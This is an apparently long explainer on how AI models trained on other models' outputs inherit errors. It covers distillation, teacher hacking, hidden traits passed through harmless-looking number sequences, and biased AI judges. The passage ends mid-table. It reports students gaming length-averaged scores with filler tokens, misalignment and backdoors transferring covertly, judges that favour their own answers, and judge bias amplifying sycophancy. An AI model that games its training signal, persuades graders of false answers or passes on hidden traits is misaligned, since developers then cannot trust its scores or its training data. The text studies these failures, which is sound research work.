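With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the forward-KL update is about 0.4 and the reverse-KL update is about 0.008, or 50 times smaller. Under reverse KL, a student that almost never ends the list early therefore gets almost no training on whether to do so. To test this explanation, Li and colleagues enlarged the reverse-KL update to match the forward-KL update at that single decision. Both students they tried this on then learned the error.

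Reverse KL only delays the copying, though. Of eight Qwen3 runs trained for 210 steps, three came to make the error as often as the teacher. A Qwen3 student that already made the error in 0.11% of its answers copied it within 42 steps. Correlated errors are therefore a particular risk, because reverse KL can quickly make a mistake more common if the student already shares it with the teacher.

A rare error can also spread by way of a common one. One student often ran past the end of the list, and the faulty teacher cured it of this but also taught it to stop early in 9% of its answers. A teacher without the planted error cured the same habit and caused almost no early stops. (Teachers can even pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them.)

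Developers often test a model by having it choose the most likely token at every step, which can miss errors copied from the teacher. Qwen3 students passed nearly all such tests, yet made the teacher's error at the teacher's rate when their answers were sampled. Li and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring error rates on sampled answers.

Each of these errors depends on the choice of a single token, and most concern the form of the output. A false belief may affect many tokens in many contexts, and the experiments don't show whether students copy such beliefs in the same way.

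### When the student has already made a mistake

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token given everything the student has written so far. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly on its own, strongly penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed naturally from the text before it.

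This could be a serious problem if most of the training text contains mistakes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 904 hard maths problems, each of which it solved at most 75% of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight set-ups they tried, even though the model's divergence from the teacher kept falling during training. One of the same training programs raised a smaller model's score on 1,319 primary-school maths problems from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a fault in the code is unlikely.

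Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher tends to continue the student's mistakes instead of correcting them. Accuracy dropped in all eight set-ups, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because most were tested on the same 30 AIME problems. Three runs of one set-up changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, and two of the trained models gained 3.3 points on the following year's problems. The explanation is also uncertain, because training directly on correct solutions lowered accuracy too, in a single run, and a teacher continuing mistakes can't have caused that drop.

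### Teacher hacking

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, studied another way distillation can fail, which they call teacher hacking by analogy with reward hacking. The student matches the teacher more closely by exploiting the teacher's imperfections, while its match with the true distribution of answers gets worse.

To measure this, they used a third model, the oracle, to stand for the truth. They trained the teacher on the oracle's answers and the student on the teacher's, using T5, an older family of Google models. In one experiment, the models summarised news articles. As the student made up to 50 passes over a fixed set of teacher answers, its distance from the teacher kept shrinking, but its distance from the oracle shrank at first and then grew.

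Teacher hacking didn't occur when either the teacher or the student generated new answers for every training pass. Stopping after one to three passes also avoided it. When the answers had to come from a fixed set, using more varied prompts or two to three answers per prompt reduced it.

Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign of teacher hacking that doesn't require an oracle. With fresh data, the student's distance from the teacher follows a straight line when plotted against training time, with both on logarithmic scales. When teacher hacking occurred, the curve departed from that line.

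However, fresh data only stops the student from overfitting to one sample of the teacher's answers. It doesn't correct the teacher's errors, so a student that copied the teacher perfectly would still make all of them.

On-policy distillation can be exploited too, although Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability. Training programs often average the scores over the length of an answer, and Wang and colleagues show that a student can take advantage of this. If 100 tokens average −0.5, adding 900 filler tokens that score zero raises the average to −0.05. A student can also write a safe opening that scores well and then stop. Both happened in their experiments, and the average score rose as accuracy fell.

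### Adjusting the teacher or its scores

Wang and colleagues tried to limit the damage by taming extreme scores. One method cuts off any score outside a fixed range. The other replaces A with a value of the same sign and size log(1 + |A|), which shrinks large scores but keeps their order. Both helped only modestly:

| Teacher | Unchanged scores | Cut off | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
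| 4B | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

The numbers are the base student's averages on the seven benchmarks. Neither method changes the sign of a score, so a correct answer that the teacher penalises still gets a penalty.

Zhan and colleagues gave the teacher extra reinforcement learning that rewarded both good performance on the task and text to which the student assigned high probability. Students of these teachers did better on maths, knowledge questions and instruction following than students trained by ordinary distillation. When the researchers instead rewarded teachers for moving away from the student, the teachers kept their own performance, but their students' performance collapsed. Two teachers with similar benchmark scores can therefore have opposite effects on a student.

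A developer using teacher-written text can discard the worse answers. Xu and colleagues had a teacher write five answers to each instruction and kept the one a reward model rated highest. Compared with ordinary sampling, this raised one student's score from 13.8 to 13.9 and another's from 16.8 to 17.4. Keeping the lowest-rated answers instead lowered the scores to 12.0 and 15.1. But the reward model is also a model, so it could make the same errors as the teacher.

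Developers can also add ground truth directly to the training signal. LMSYS describes training software that adds a task-completion reward to the teacher's score. If the two simply add up, a reward of more than 1.1 for a correct answer would outweigh the teacher's penalty in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. But this works only on tasks where the developer can check the answer.

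## Unwanted traits passed on in harmless-looking data

A student can pick up an unwanted trait from a teacher's answers even when all of them are acceptable, so checking the answers and removing the wrong ones may not prevent it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

### The experiment

The basic version has five steps:

1. Give the teacher a trait, for example with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation) that tells it to love owls.
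2. Have the teacher write something unrelated, such as a continuation of a list of numbers. In an example from Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the list begins 192, 437, 362 and the teacher's continuation begins 654, 823, 571.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a student on the rest. It starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the system prompt.
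5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud's student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned teacher models to be broadly misaligned, meaning they behaved harmfully across many topics. Students picked up this behaviour from number sequences too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

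*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in Qwen2.5-7B. After the model trained on numbers from a malicious teacher, 29.5% of its answers were malicious, up from none. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure after training was only 0.6%. Preferences also transferred unevenly. Qwen's rate of choosing owls rose from 1.1% to 30.7%, but its rate for cats rose only from 1.7% to 6.5%, and repeated runs varied widely.

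In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) also trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the trait, to check whether fine-tuning on any teacher's numbers would change a model's preferences. Across five models, the probability of naming the target animal rose by an average of 3.0 points when the teacher had the trait and 0.03 points when it did not.

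*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that learned capabilities and backdoors (behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger) can transfer, just as preferences can.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights (another word for parameters). For a squared-error loss, the argument runs as follows:

1. Both models start with weights θ₀. Training the teacher to have the trait changes its weights to θ₀ + d.
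2. This change slightly alters the teacher's output on almost any input, including unrelated ones. If d is small, the output changes by about Jd, where J is a matrix of how strongly each output depends on each weight.
3. The student trains to remove the difference between its output and the teacher's. One small step changes its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size.
4. The dot product of this step with d is η|Jd|², which can't be negative. If it is positive, a small enough step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's, as *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also shows.

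The inputs don't need to be related to the trait, because the student moves towards the teacher as a whole and the trait is part of what makes the teacher different. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The argument covers only one small training step, but training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests longer training on a small network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student was trained only to copy three of the teacher's spare outputs, which had no assigned meaning, on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

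The student's updates pointed only very slightly towards better digit recognition, but did so in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, but it copied the spare outputs as well as before.

### One steering vector carries a prompted trait

A system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so the passing on of traits from prompted teachers needs a further explanation. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text). They calculated the vector by subtracting the model's average activations with a neutral prompt from its average activations with the trait prompt.

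They then ran an ablation test, in which they kept the teacher's trait prompt but removed the vector from its activations while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on those numbers showed almost none of the effect. In a steering test, they dropped the prompt and added the vector instead, and the students acquired the trait.

Training also shifted the students' activations in nearly the same direction as the teacher's vector. Undoing the shift removed more than half of the trait, but not all, so the vector isn't a complete explanation.

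Adding an owl vector makes a model more likely to mention owls. It also changes unrelated output, such as which numbers the model picks, in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of owls but leaves the number patterns, and the student can reproduce those patterns by learning the vector, which then makes it favour owls. This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen, adding the vector never made the untrained model favour the animal, and the student didn't pick up any of those four preferences.

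### Transfer between different models

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma students on one another's numbers, fewer than 1% of answers were malicious in each of the six combinations. In the same experiment, a Qwen student with a Qwen teacher gave malicious answers 45% of the time.

Shared weights aren't strictly necessary, though. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on number sequences and counted the runs in which a student favoured the target animal more than any control student did. These are the results for small Pythia models, with OLMo as the other architecture:

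| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits passed between different models more easily with on-policy distillation. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, although the text never mentioned bears. In this set-up, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, including animal names. When training used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer, which means much of the signal was not very well hidden.

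The main experiments used reverse KL. In Li and colleagues' tests, reverse KL was slow to pass on rare errors that depended on a single token, but it may protect less against a preference that slightly shifts many probabilities at once.

### Paraphrases and selected preference pairs

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary language can pass a preference from one model to another. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Training a student model on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with training on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The preference for elephants and wolves rose by only 2 to 3 points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

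The student's preference for dolphins rose almost as much (18 points) when the sentences were hostile to dolphins, such as one calling them "vicious bullies". However, a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the hostile sentences didn't lower the student's preference for dolphins, so the hostile content itself may have little effect.

A biased model can also pass on a trait by choosing data others wrote. In logit-linear selection, a model scores each pair in an existing preference dataset by how much a prompt for the trait increases its preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. The developer then trains on the highest-scoring pairs.

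In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a 1B OLMo 2 model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs in this way, once with a sycophantic prompt and once with a malicious one. DPO on the selected pairs strengthened the corresponding trait more than DPO on random pairs. Unlike the number sequences, these pairs also affected students unrelated to the model that selected the pairs.

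Something similar can happen without anyone planning it. The size-labelled pairs behind Olmo 3's increase in sycophancy also look harmless. Blank and colleagues had a judge check the answers, and it found agreement with the user's stated view in 5.9% of the chosen ones and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs most closely linked to the sycophantic behaviour didn't reduce that behaviour.

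### Good answers don't certify the teacher

The clearest evidence comes from maths. Yanagisawa and colleagues had teacher models with a favourite animal solve primary-school problems, and kept only solutions that reached the correct answer and didn't mention the animal. Training on these solutions still raised the student models' probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and by 13.3 points for Gemma 3 4B. The probability barely changed when the teacher was neutral. The assumption that the teacher is right held for every final answer in the training data, but the students still acquired a trait unrelated to maths.

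Checking answers one at a time misses the trait because each answer carries so little of it. Liu and colleagues measure the evidence in a response r to a prompt p as

G = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p)

G averages zero or more over the biased teacher's responses, but it can easily be negative for a single response. If the average is 0.05, one response would typically give odds of only about 1.05 to 1, even to an inspector who knew the exact trait prompt. Over 10,000 responses, G would total about 500, which gives odds of e⁵⁰⁰ to 1. Training can add up this evidence across responses, but an inspector who judges each response separately can't.

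Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. A model can pass on a trait just by selecting data, so the record would also need to include any model that filtered or ranked the data.

### Reducing the transfer

Yanagisawa and colleagues propose liminal training, which adds a penalty when the student's token probabilities move away from those of the original model. The penalty stays at full strength for the first pass through the data, then falls steadily to zero. It cut the average gain in the trait from 3.0 to 0.2 points on number sequences and from 3.3 to 0.9 on maths solutions. The students' maths scores improved by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty, but Llama 3 8B improved by about 7 points less with it. Each training step also needs an extra run of the original model. The researchers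 couldn't reliably produce subliminal misalignment in their models, so they didn't test the method on it.

In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, liminal training reduced the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%. It slowed the transfer at first, but the student caught up as the penalty faded.

Liu and colleagues' alternative targets one known trait. They use a fixed set of test questions to track how far the student has drifted towards the trait, and penalise the student only when the drift leaves a narrow band. This lowered Qwen's rate of malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% and its preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task, but Llama lost about 4 points of accuracy in the animal experiments. The method requires a developer to know which trait to look for, but *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes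 acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

Restricting how much a student can change may increase the transfer of a hidden trait. Feng and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named cats 3% of the time when they updated all its weights, but 87% of the time when they trained only a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of added weights. Penalties on large weight changes also increased the transfer. They suspect that such limits favour simple solutions, and that simple solutions express the hidden trait more strongly. It isn't clear how these results fit with the success of liminal training. Most of the penalties Feng and colleagues tested acted on weights rather than outputs, but strengthening the DPO penalty, which acts on outputs, also increased the transfer.

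### Putting the hidden trait into words

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, tries to recover the teacher's prompt from the data. It relies on the fact that, in theory, no other system prompt predicts the data as well as the one that produced it. SALVE has three steps:

1. Replace the model's system prompt with 128 trainable vectors, and adjust them until the model predicts the data as well as possible. The model's weights stay fixed.
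2. Ask the model to state its system prompt.
3. Build the reply sentence by sentence. In each of 12 rounds, generate 64 candidates, score each on 256 training examples and keep the best four.

When the data was number sequences from teacher models with a strong preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. Seven methods that search for a prompt without having the model describe trained vectors in words named the right animal in none of their 20 attempts. An older method that does have the model describe them named it in 17. The search in step 3 takes about 197,000 example evaluations, roughly 20 passes over the 10,000-example dataset, in addition to the training in step 1.

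SALVE also worked on the preference pairs selected for sycophancy or misalignment. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another model could usually guess the trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost never led to such a guess. However, the recovered prompts can include invented details, and one sycophantic prompt included irrelevant remarks about carbohydrates.

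The method even found the animal in datasets that had hardly affected the student. Llama 3 models showed little sign of the trait after ordinary training, but they acquired it when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to the system prompt or trained only the model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token). A test that finds no trait in the student is therefore weak evidence that its training data is clean. SALVE has so far been tested only on data deliberately built to carry a trait, and a single recovered prompt may describe only the strongest of several traits.

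## AI feedback: a stronger model grades the answers

In AI feedback, the student writes its own answers and a stronger model, the judge, only grades them. The student doesn't copy anyone's text, so in principle it could learn to write better answers than the judge can. That depends on the judge giving better answers higher grades, and the method has no step that checks this.

### From sampled answers to a trained model

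Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, describe the usual pipeline:

1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on answers from a teacher.
2. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each new prompt.
3. A judge, which they call the critic, picks the better answer.
4. A reward model learns to score the preferred answer above the other one.
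5. Reinforcement learning trains the student to maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the student, and π_ref is the model from step 1. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from π_ref. DPO can replace steps 4 and 5.

The judge's verdict replaces ground truth at step 3. The later steps receive only the name of the winner, so they cannot reveal a mistaken verdict. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines that use model judges treat the verdicts as ground truth or apply rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times.

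Training can turn a slight lean in the verdicts into near certainty. Suppose the judge prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one with probability p. A reward model that fits these verdicts perfectly scores the two answers log [p/(1 − p)] apart. A student that fully maximises the formula in step 5 then has its odds of writing the right answer instead of the wrong one multiplied by

[p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

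With β = 0.1 and p = 0.6, the odds rise 58-fold. With p = 0.4, they fall 58-fold, and a student that starts at even odds ends up choosing the right answer less than 2% of the time. Real training usually stops well before this point, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. A judge might favor the wrong answer because it can't answer the question, because it would have made the same mistake, or because the wrong answer agrees with the user.

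The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). The paper's method starts from a short list of written principles, the constitution. In the first stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, then trains on the rewrites. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices train a reward model. The researchers used no human labels for harmful content. They wanted to test whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, and to get a model that explained its objections to a request instead of dodging it. They also wanted to make the principles open to inspection and to be able to change them without collecting new human labels.

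Harmlessness can rarely be checked against a test suite or a verified solution, so the grading model's verdict mostly replaces a person's interpretation of the principles. Later pipelines used the same grading step for maths, code and factual questions, where an answer can be objectively wrong.

### What a strong judge offers

Model judges are far cheaper than human ones. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. But AI feedback may not be cheaper than distillation, because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, reading and comparing two answers can take more computing than writing one.

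*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found that models trained on AI feedback performed about as well as those trained on human feedback, both at summarising text and at helpful and harmless dialogue. Students improved on their fine-tuned starting point even when the judge was the same size, or was the same model that training started from. In that last case the judge has no information that the student lacks, so the student probably improves because comparing answers is easier than writing them.

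Strong judges also agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Yang and colleagues cite MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, on which GPT-4 agreed with human raters 80 to 85% of the time and the raters agreed with one another 81 to 82% of the time. *SoK* (2026), a review of how models grade legal answers, reports that in American legal research, model judges agreed with attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, and the attorneys agreed with one another at 0.64. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

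In the legal study, however, attorneys had already done the hard part by writing a checklist of yes-or-no items for each question, which the judges only had to apply. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that a model's grades on a Polish exam for membership of a public procurement tribunal differed substantially from the examiners'.

Consistency is another advantage, though a limited one. Yang and colleagues' two judges, from OpenAI and Google, gave scores within one point of each other on a ten-point scale for 91.4% of the answers. The rank correlation between their scores was only 0.66, so much of that closeness probably comes from the narrow range of scores they used. Human raters aren't very consistent either. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), three analysts marked answers as correct or incorrect with a verified solution in front of them, and they were unanimous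 only 54% of the time.

Lambert recommends trying AI feedback first, and expects larger operations to add human feedback later. He also notes that claims that AI feedback can fully replace human data rest mainly on chat tasks, where ratings depend a good deal on style.

### When the judge is stronger than the teacher

Some of the reported gains from AI feedback might come from switching to a better model between steps, regardless of whether that model writes answers or grades them. Sharma and colleagues noticed that popular pipelines used answers from GPT-3.5 for the fine-tuning in step 1 and verdicts from the stronger GPT-4 in step 3.

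The experiments used several base models and one set of prompts. The standard pipeline fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained it on GPT-4's verdicts for the rest. For most models, this raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 percentage points compared with fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, with no feedback stage, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 was both the teacher and the judge, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude.

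The comparison was biased towards AI feedback, because GPT-4 both graded the training pairs and judged the final win rates, using the same prompt. Even so, a student trained on GPT-4's grades had no higher a win rate than one trained to imitate GPT-4's answers.

A simulation by Sharma and colleagues suggests why. It used a problem with 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. A student that learned from comparisons of its own answers did worse than one that imitated the teacher, even when the judge's verdicts were always correct, because the student's attempts included almost no good answers to reward. The simulation also implies that feedback could overtake imitation once the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher.

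These experiments used models from 2023 and general instructions, and GPT-4 or Claude evaluated the results. They show that training on a stronger model's verdicts can pass its preferences on to the student, as distillation also does. They don't show whether any of the students became more accurate.

### Judging depends on knowing

A high average agreement with people can hide poor judgment on hard questions. Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in maths, reasoning, business and finance, then asked five of those models to grade them. They separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table gives four judges' agreement with the human analysts, where 1 is perfect:

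| Judge | Questions it got right | Questions it got wrong | Questions it got wrong, with a human-written solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Three of the four judges were much less reliable when grading answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. The fourth, Yi, graded poorly whether or not it could answer the question. Giving the judges a correct solution written by a person largely removed the problem. With these solutions, the small judge Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the analysts more than the stronger GPT-4o did with solutions written by a model.

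The judge's own solution helped overall only when the judge could already answer the question. Model-written solutions can also be wrong without anyone noticing. MT-Bench came with 40 GPT-4 solutions to maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of them incorrect or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3, so a judge that relied on it would have marked every correct answer wrong. Human-written solutions take a long time to produce, however. Each of the 160 new business and finance questions took about an hour to create.

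*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) appears at first to show an even larger effect. Eleven judges marked answers from three weaker models as correct or incorrect. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8 as a judge on questions it had itself answered correctly and 32.7 on the others. The score is F1, which combines the share of its "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct answers it recognised.

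Most of that gap may come from the mix of answers rather than the judging. Weaker models usually also fail the questions that the judge fails, so the second group contains few right answers, and F1 drops when right answers are rare. If 80% of the answers in the first group and 20% in the second were right, a judge that marked every answer as correct would score 88.9 on the first and 33.3 on the second. The judges did mark too large a share of answers as correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU-Pro.

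After controlling for whether the graded answer was right, Lin and colleagues found that the correlation between answering a question correctly and grading an answer to it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. Judges grade better on questions they can answer, but they still often misgrade answers to those questions. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored only around 60 on other models' wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly.

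One remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and then grade against its own answer. This raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, it improved grading only for judges that got more than half the questions right, because a judge whose own answer is wrong marks down correct answers.

Judges also have trouble with answers they couldn't have improved themselves. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard prompts. One kind of error left out a crucial detail, such as the condition that makes a database command delete only inactive accounts instead of every user. Two models then tried to repair each answer, with and without a hint about the error.

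In the main test, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of repairs by the smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In each pair, only the repair written with the hint had removed the error. Gemini picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the same error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the hint. Some errors may be hard to notice, which would explain why Gemini failed both to fix them unaided and to pick the corrected answer.

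On real conversations, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the answer that dealt with the user's complaint in only 34% of cases for one repairing model and 54% for the other. These figures are less reliable because a model also labeled which answers dealt with the complaint, and its labels matched a human check only weakly (kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

### How shared mistakes distort the grades

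A judge's errors also tend to match those of the models it grades. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a four-option test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

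Kim and colleagues then treated one model's answers as correct and graded the other models against them. Each model used as the judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

To see why, suppose a judge gets 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right. It grades a weaker model that gets 600 right and a stronger one that gets 900 right, and it counts an answer as correct if it matches its own. Suppose also that when the judge and a graded model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time:

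| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and so is the judge | 550 | 770 |
| Right, but the judge is wrong | 50 | 130 |
| Wrong, with the judge's own wrong answer | 90 | 42 |
| Wrong, with a different answer from the judge's | 310 | 58 |
| **True accuracy** | **60%** | **90%** |
| **Accuracy according to the judge** | **64%** | **81.2%** |

The judge gives credit for the answers in the first and third rows. The weaker model gains 90 points from mistakes it shares with the judge and loses 50 for correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong. The stronger model gains 42 and loses 130. The judge's grades therefore show a gap of 17 percentage points between the models, when the true gap is 30.

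The weaker model's grade is higher because it shares mistakes with the judge. If their errors were independent, only about 27 wrong answers would match, and the judge would grade the weaker model at 51%.

The judge's errors matter more in training than in ranking. A student rewarded by this judge gets full marks only if it reproduces all the judge's answers, including the 200 wrong ones. A student that answered every question correctly would score 80%. The reward therefore pushes the student towards the judge's answers, much as distillation does.

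This is a limiting case, because a real judge also reads the explanation, and a good explanation might lead it to accept an answer it wouldn't have given. A student stronger than its judge might also learn to persuade the judge to accept false answers. Kim and colleagues recommend using verified answers to measure each judge's error rate separately for each model it grades.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

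The overlap in mistakes is greatest when a judge grades its own answers. A strong model that prefers its own answer is often right, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual and coding questions with verifiable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

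They define harmful self-preference propensity as

HSPP = (times the judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one) / (times its own answer is wrong and the other is right)

and average it over the seven other models. Ties don't count as preferring its own answer.

When stronger models preferred their own answers, those answers were mostly correct. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in about 97% of the cases where it chose its own answer. Yet when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time on these problems and 73% of the time on factual questions. This rate is its HSPP. On both kinds of question, more capable judges made fewer mistakes but tended to have a higher HSPP. The link between capability and HSPP was weaker for code.

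Both figures can be high at once because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 such disagreements, and the judge chooses it in all 95 of those cases and in 4 of the other 5. Then 95 of the 99 choices in its own favour (96%) are correct, but it rejects 4 of the 5 corrections it is offered (80%). A developer who relies on a strong judge to catch its own rare mistakes will usually find that it misses them.

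The trend may partly reflect which questions each model gets wrong. A strong model's mistakes are often on problems with a tempting wrong answer, while a weak model also fails on easy problems where its mistake is obvious on a second look. Whatever the cause, reasoning more before giving a verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

Chen and colleagues also report that models that were better at a task were better at judging answers to it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. Some of this correlation comes from their set-up, because every pair included the judge's own answer. A judge that always chose its own answer would look more accurate the better it was at the task.

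A model can still favour its own answers when it isn't told who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. The models then ranked all the answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank the other seven models gave it and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2.

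All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it didn't correspond to the quality of the answers. On 200 of the questions, the bias was 1.24 places when the names were hidden and 1.15 when the researchers showed them. The judges probably respond to something in the text, such as a familiar style or way of reasoning.

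Removing the grading criteria made little difference. The judges then agreed with their earlier verdicts on 91.5% of pairs, and the average bias was 1.26 places, so they were consistent but biased. The study doesn't show whether a judge or the other seven came closer to the medical truth, because the doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. If only one model knew a relevant fact, it would also rank its own answer higher than the others did.

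Yang and colleagues compared answers that their two scoring models had rated as almost equal in quality. Among 20 models, the more capable ones often showed no less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. The bias fell by 31.5% on average when judges compared the answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, instead of giving a single overall verdict.

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. A panel can dilute each judge's bias toward its own style, but not the mistakes that the judges share.

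## How a judge that favours agreement trains sycophancy

All the judges on a panel may prefer answers that agree with the user. Like any other bias in their verdicts, this preference can start out slight and grow during training.

### How training enlarges a slight preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when a judge that favours agreement trains sycophancy. The paper is about human feedback, but its proofs use only the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another, so they apply equally to a model judge.

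If reinforcement learning ran all the way to its optimum, the trained model would write answer y to prompt x with probability

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base is the model before this stage, r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. It is the inverse of the β in the earlier formulas, so a larger β now means a bigger change.

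Suppose a user states a false belief. The true answer has a base probability of 0.7 and a reward of 0. A false answer that agrees with the user has a base probability of 0.3 and a reward of 0.5. A reward model would learn this 0.5 difference in reward from a judge that prefers the false answer 62% of the time.

| β | True answer: probability × exp(βr) | False answer: probability × exp(βr) | Share of false answers |
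|---|---|---|---|
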